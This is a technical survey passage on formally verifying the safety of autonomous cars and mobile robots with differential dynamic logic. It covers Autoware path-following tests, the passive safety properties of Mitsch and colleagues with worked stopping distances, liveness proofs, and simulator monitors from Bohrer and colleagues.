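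Using KeYmaera X, Ishii proved that the vehicle always stays within a narrow band around the arc, and that its speed is in the target range whenever it is at the waypoint. Ishii also proved a liveness theorem, which states that a moving vehicle with the waypoint ahead of it can get there at the right speed. Similar proofs for the robot model already existed, but they relied on proof commands that recent versions of KeYmaera X no longer offer, so Ishii had to rebuild them from scratch.

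To compare the model with the software, Ishii ran Autoware on 163 simulated routes through the Shinjuku district of Tokyo and split the recordings into short stretches, each ending at a waypoint. A hand-written monitor then checked whether each stretch met the conditions of the model. Ishii used a simple simulator and AWSIM, which has a physics engine. With tolerances of 0.2 m for position and 0.8 m/s for speed, the results were:

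| Outcome | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Met all conditions and reached the waypoint | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met all conditions but missed the waypoint | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Broke a condition but reached the waypoint | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a condition and missed the waypoint | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Did not meet the starting condition | 9.4% | 11.2% |

The zeros in the second row are the most encouraging result, and they held for every tolerance Ishii tried. They also exceed what the liveness theorem guarantees, which is only that some run reaches the waypoint. The figures in the first row depend heavily on the tolerance, dropping to 63.9% and 43.7% at 5 cm. Ishii concludes that Autoware follows its path to within about 0.2 to 0.4 m and 0.8 m/s. The percentages exclude 7 routes in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM because planning or control failures left no recordings of them.

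The monitor ran on recordings, so it could not intervene during a drive, although Ishii considers it fast enough to do so. More importantly, the model contains no other vehicles, and Ishii leaves collision avoidance to future work. The study therefore shows how well Autoware follows a path, but not whether it keeps a safe distance.

Another option is to prove properties of the program code itself. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues (2026), does this for a small Java program that brakes a car at a stop sign. dL has only real numbers, whereas Java integers can overflow and have to be rounded, so the team verified the Java code in KeY, a prover for Java, and the car's motion in KeYmaera X. The program uses the familiar stopping condition in whole numbers, and allows for rounding by treating the car as one unit faster and one unit closer to the sign than measured.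 A new logic combines the two results into a theorem that the car never passes the sign. The team checked the logic's rules in the prover Isabelle, but did the final combination for the car by hand.

A neural network can't be checked by reading its code in this way, so Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, check that in every state satisfying the invariant, the network outputs an acceleration that the proved control conditions allow. A cruise controller that passes this check is safe for a trip of any length.

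In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), Prebet, Teuber and Platzer applied the method to two networks trained to drive on a simulated highway. They first proved control conditions for a car with another car ahead of it or behind it, allowing reaction time and braking power to vary during the trip. They also found that the simulator did not match the written specification of the driving task and tried to correct the differences. When they checked the networks, they still found many situations in which the networks chose an unsafe action.

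## Ground robots: what counts as avoiding a collision

The highway theorem assumes that every car obeys the same controller. A robot in a hospital or warehouse moves among people and vehicles whose movements it does not control, and one of them may run into it while it stands still. No controller can prevent that, so nobody can prove that the robot will never be in a collision. Anyone who wants a proof must first decide which collisions the robot has to avoid.

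*Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) explains why complete safety is unattainable. If a person can walk at up to 1 m/s in any direction, the area where they might be is a disc whose radius grows by a metre every second. The disc eventually covers the whole building, so no path is certain to stay free. Earlier researchers avoided this problem by making assumptions that rarely hold, for instance that the robot is several times faster than everything around it. Bouraine and colleagues instead guaranteed only that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens, on the principle "better guarantee less than guarantee nothing".

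They took the name for this guarantee, passive safety, from *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios* (Maček, Vasquez and colleagues, 2009), which also describes a stricter version called passive friendly safety. In *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* (2013), Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer wrote both as dL formulas and proved them in KeYmaera. Vogelbacher joined them for the 2017 article, which adds two more safety properties and proofs that the robot can reach a goal.

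### The robot and its surroundings

The model builds on the dynamic window method, a way for a wheeled robot to choose its next movement. Each possible movement is a circular arc with a forward speed and a turning speed. The method discards the arcs on which the robot couldn't stop before the nearest obstacle and those whose speeds its motors can't reach in the next moment. It then picks the remaining arc that best serves the goal. Mitsch and colleagues left out this last step and proved that every remaining arc is safe, so their result holds however the robot chooses among them.

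The robot in the model is a point that only drives forwards, and the obstacles are enlarged to make up for its missing size. Its heading is a vector with components d₁ and d₂, which change with the turning speed ω:

d₁′ = −ω·d₂,  d₂′ = ω·d₁

These equations describe the same motion as a sine and a cosine but contain only products, which keeps the arithmetic decidable. The proof uses a differential invariant to show that a robot that has driven 50 cm is still inside a square that extends 50 cm from its starting point in each direction. It does this without calculating where on the arc the robot is.

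Obstacles may move in almost any way, even reversing on the spot or changing speed instantly, as long as they never exceed a maximum speed V. In one version of the model, they can do this any number of times between two decisions of the robot. The controller checks one arbitrary obstacle per cycle, and the proof covers every possible choice, including the nearest obstacle. Another version tracks each obstacle separately in quantified dL, the logic used in the highway proofs.

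### Four safety properties

Static safety means that the robot never touches a stationary obstacle. Any collision would be the robot's fault, since nothing else moves. The robot may accelerate or choose a new arc only when it has the distance to the obstacle required in the barrier example. For a robot at v = 1 m/s with A = b = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, that distance is 0.71 m. The original dynamic window method ignores reaction time and requires only the braking distance, 0.5 m.

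Passive safety means that the robot never collides with anything while it is moving. In the worst case, an obstacle heads straight for the robot at speed V until the robot has stopped, which takes up to ε + (v + Aε)/b seconds. The required distance becomes

v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

In the example, the robot needs up to 1.2 s to stop, so an obstacle with V = 1 m/s adds 1.2 m to the required distance, for a total of 1.91 m. If people may run at 3 m/s, the robot needs 4.31 m.

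A passively safe robot can still cause a collision or, as Mitsch and colleagues put it, "go kamikaze". For example, it may pull out in front of a forklift and stop a centimetre short of it. If the forklift then hits it, the robot counts as safe because it was standing still.

Passive friendly safety rules this out by requiring the robot to leave others enough room to stop. If an obstacle reacts within τ seconds and brakes with at least b_o, it needs up to V²/2b_o + τV to stop, and the robot must add this to its own distance. With τ = 0.1 s and b_o = 1 m/s², the extra room is 0.6 m and the total is 2.51 m.

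The proof of this property has two halves. The first proves a [α]φ statement, that the robot always leaves the extra room while it moves. The second proves a ⟨α⟩φ statement, that the obstacle can then stop without touching the robot by braking in a straight line alone. For the second half, Mitsch and colleagues had to model the obstacle's braking realistically, because an obstacle that can stop instantly trivially avoids every collision. The model still allows the obstacle not to brake, in which case the obstacle is responsible for any collision.

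All these distances assume that the robot can see in every direction. A robot with only a forward camera can't keep 1.91 m away from something behind it. Even with a full view, passive safety may require the robot to stop for a person close behind it when driving on would be safer.

Passive orientation safety therefore makes the robot responsible only for obstacles that it could see when it chose its current arc. It keeps the same distance from them as under passive safety. If something from outside its field of view hits it, the other party is to blame. The robot must also be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see. On a circular arc, it leaves a field of view of angle γ once it has turned through γ, so the arc up to that point must be longer than the static distance. With a 90° field of view, the robot in the example must slow down before taking a curve with a radius below about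 45 cm. If every robot and vehicle takes responsibility for the 180° ahead of it, moving robots don't collide.

This division of blame is harsh on anyone the robot can't see. If a child hidden behind a parked car when the robot chose its arc then ran out, the collision would not count against the robot. Bouraine and colleagues are stricter and treat every point the robot can't see, including those hidden behind objects, as a possible moving obstacle.

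### Imperfect sensors and brakes

Real robots can measure their position and speed only approximately, and they brake less effectively on a wet floor. Mitsch and colleagues extended the passive safety proof to cover these errors, using a symbolic parameter for the maximum size of each.

An error in the robot's own position adds directly to the distance it needs. If the position may be off by 10 cm, the robot in the example needs 2.01 m instead of 1.91 m. An error in speed matters more, because the formula squares the speed and because a faster robot takes longer to stop, which gives an obstacle more time to approach. A robot that measures its speed as 1 m/s but may be driving at 1.1 m/s needs about 2.14 m.

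Weak brakes increase the required distance far more. The model multiplies every commanded acceleration by a factor that lies between a known minimum and 1 and can change from one control cycle to the next. In the worst case, the robot accelerates at full power on dry ground and then has to brake on a slippery patch. If the brakes can lose half their power, the required distance rises to about 3.6 m.

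Each proof covers every error of one kind up to a stated bound, so none covers a robot with all three kinds at once.

For many quantities, an engineer knows only a probability distribution, not a firm limit. Mitsch and colleagues suggest, for example, setting V two standard deviations above the average speed of obstacles. The theorem is still true for that V, but it applies only to obstacles no faster than V, so the robot is safe only with some probability. If speeds are normally distributed, about 2% of obstacles are faster than V, and a robot that passes hundreds of people a day will meet several of them.

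### Reaching a goal

To show that the safety conditions leave room for useful work, Mitsch and colleagues also proved liveness properties for two tasks.

In the simpler task, the robot drives along a straight line to a waypoint, with no obstacles. It has to stop inside a goal region, and near that region it must keep to an approach speed, which Mitsch and colleagues compare to trains slowly entering a station. The region has to be long enough for the approach speed. For example, a robot approaching at 1 m/s, with b = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, needs a region longer than 0.6 m. They prove that some run takes the robot into the region and that no run takes it past the far end.

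To prove that the robot arrives, the proof uses a measure of progress, because an invariant only describes what stays the same. The measure is a condition that holds if the robot can reach the goal within n more control cycles, and the proof shows that one cycle can always reduce n by one. Here the condition is that continuing at the current speed for n cycles would take the robot into the goal region.

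In the other task, the robot has to cross an intersection while an obstacle approaches on the other road. If the obstacle stopped permanently in the intersection, no controller could get the robot across, so the model gives the obstacle a minimum speed. The robot goes first if it can pass safely in front, and otherwise lets the obstacle pass. Mitsch and colleagues proved that the two are never at the crossing point at the same time and that the robot gets across in at least one run of the model.

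As with the trains, proving that some run succeeds doesn't guarantee that the robot arrives. A run here also includes the obstacle's choices, so the robot might get across only if the obstacle cooperates. An appendix therefore proves stronger theorems, in which every run meets a deadline. These theorems require a controller that can no longer brake or wait without a reason.

For the intersection, the deadline must allow time for the obstacle to pass and then for the robot to reach the crossing point. Suppose the obstacle is 3 m from the crossing point and never drives slower than 0.5 m/s. It passes that point within 6 s. The robot may notice this 0.1 s late and then has to accelerate at full power. If it is standing 2 m from the crossing point and A is 1 m/s², it needs another 2 s to get there. Every run therefore meets any deadline later than 8.1 s.

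### The effort and the resulting speeds

| What the proof establishes | Lines of proof script | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | 12 | 89 |
| Passive safety | 12 | 268 |
| Passive friendly safety | 45 | 407 |
| Passive orientation safety | 15 | 1,006 |
| The robot can reach a waypoint | 32 | 125 |
| The robot can cross an intersection | 234 | 182 |

The times are for KeYmaera X on a laptop processor, and the script length shows roughly how much people had to help the prover. The orientation safety proof needed little help, but arithmetic took 934 of its 1,006 seconds. The intersection proof needed little arithmetic but a lot of help, because people had to split it into a phase in which the obstacle passes and one in which the robot crosses, and find a measure of progress for each.

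To see whether a robot that obeys these conditions is still useful, Mitsch and colleagues calculated how fast it could drive indoors. With A = b = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.05 s, the maximum speeds are:

| Distance to the nearest obstacle | Static safety | Passive safety, V = 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 m (corridor) | 1.48 m/s | 0.77 m/s |
| 0.25 m (door) | 0.61 m/s | 0.12 m/s |

They consider these speeds reasonable for indoor use. That is fair for the corridor, but at 0.12 m/s the robot takes more than eight seconds to drive one metre through a door. It is this slow because the passive safety model assumes the door frame might move towards the robot at 1 m/s. The version that tracks obstacles separately gives each its own maximum speed, so a robot that can recognise a door frame could set the frame's maximum speed to zero and drive through at 0.61 m/s if nobody else is near.

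The distances are also longer than necessary for other reasons. The robot compares distances along two fixed axes and requires only one of them to be large enough, which matches the square used in the proof. If a person is 1.9 m to the east and 1.9 m to the north, the robot must brake because neither distance reaches 1.91 m, even though the person is almost 2.7 m away. The square is especially oversized on tight curves. A robot that drives 4 m around a circle with a circumference of 2 m completes two laps and is never more than 64 cm from where it started, but the rule reserves 4 m in every direction.

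Mitsch and colleagues proved two refinements that reduce this caution. One uses the acceleration the robot chooses instead of the maximum. In the example with ε = 0.1 s, a robot that holds its speed then needs 1.70 m instead of 1.91 m. The other lets the robot drive along an arc if it will stop before any obstacle can reach the circle that the arc is part of. An obstacle then only has to be more than 1.2 m from that circle, even if it is closer to the robot than the old rule allows. A more realistic model of how pedestrians move, proposed as future work in the 2013 paper, could shorten the distances further. None of the robot's distances comes with a proof that it is necessary, unlike Platzer and Quesel's braking conditions for trains.

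The proofs assume that the robot's sensors report every obstacle, or at least every one in its field of view. Mitsch and colleagues treat whether the model is realistic as a separate question, and rely on a runtime monitor to check, for example, that no obstacle moves faster than V. But the monitor depends on the same sensors, so it can't detect a glass door that they miss.

### Following a path instead

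In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) leave obstacles out of their model. They argue that proofs of collision avoidance often need restrictive assumptions about how many obstacles there are and how they move. Their robot follows a path of lines and arcs from one waypoint to the next, within a set tolerance. They rely on planning software, which they did not verify, to choose a path free of obstacles. Ishii later adapted their model for Autoware.

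They proved that whenever the robot is within the tolerance of a waypoint, its speed is within that waypoint's limits. Their liveness theorem has the nested form [α]⟨β⟩φ, meaning that whatever the robot has done so far, if it is still moving and the waypoint is still ahead, some choice of accelerations takes it there at a permitted speed. The robot can drive along curves and no longer has to stop at every waypoint, as it did in the 2017 work. The safety proof took 279 user interactions and the liveness proof 589, but the finished scripts run in 23 and 73 seconds.

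Bohrer and colleagues used VeriPhy to generate machine-code monitors from the proved model, then tested them on a car in AirSim, a driving simulator whose physics is more detailed than the model's. The 1 m tolerance had to cover the differences between the model's physics and the simulator's, but not sensor errors, since the guarantee assumes perfect sensing. They compared amateur human drivers with several steering programs, including a crude one that only switches between hard left and hard right, and smoother ones that steer more sharply the further the car is off its path.

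The controller monitor rarely had to step in and rejected at most 4.7% of commands on any course. The model monitor, which checks whether the car moves as the model predicts, failed much more often:

| Course | Crude steering | Slowest smooth steering | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | 36.8% | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns, low speed | 18.6% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Wide curves, high speed | did not finish | 66% | 48% |

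Bohrer and colleagues recorded no safety violations, and they conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time. Their conclusion holds for the smooth steering on the two slower courses. On the fast course, at an average of 29.5 m/s, the car departed from the model in about two thirds of the checks, and the theorem did not cover its motion at those times.
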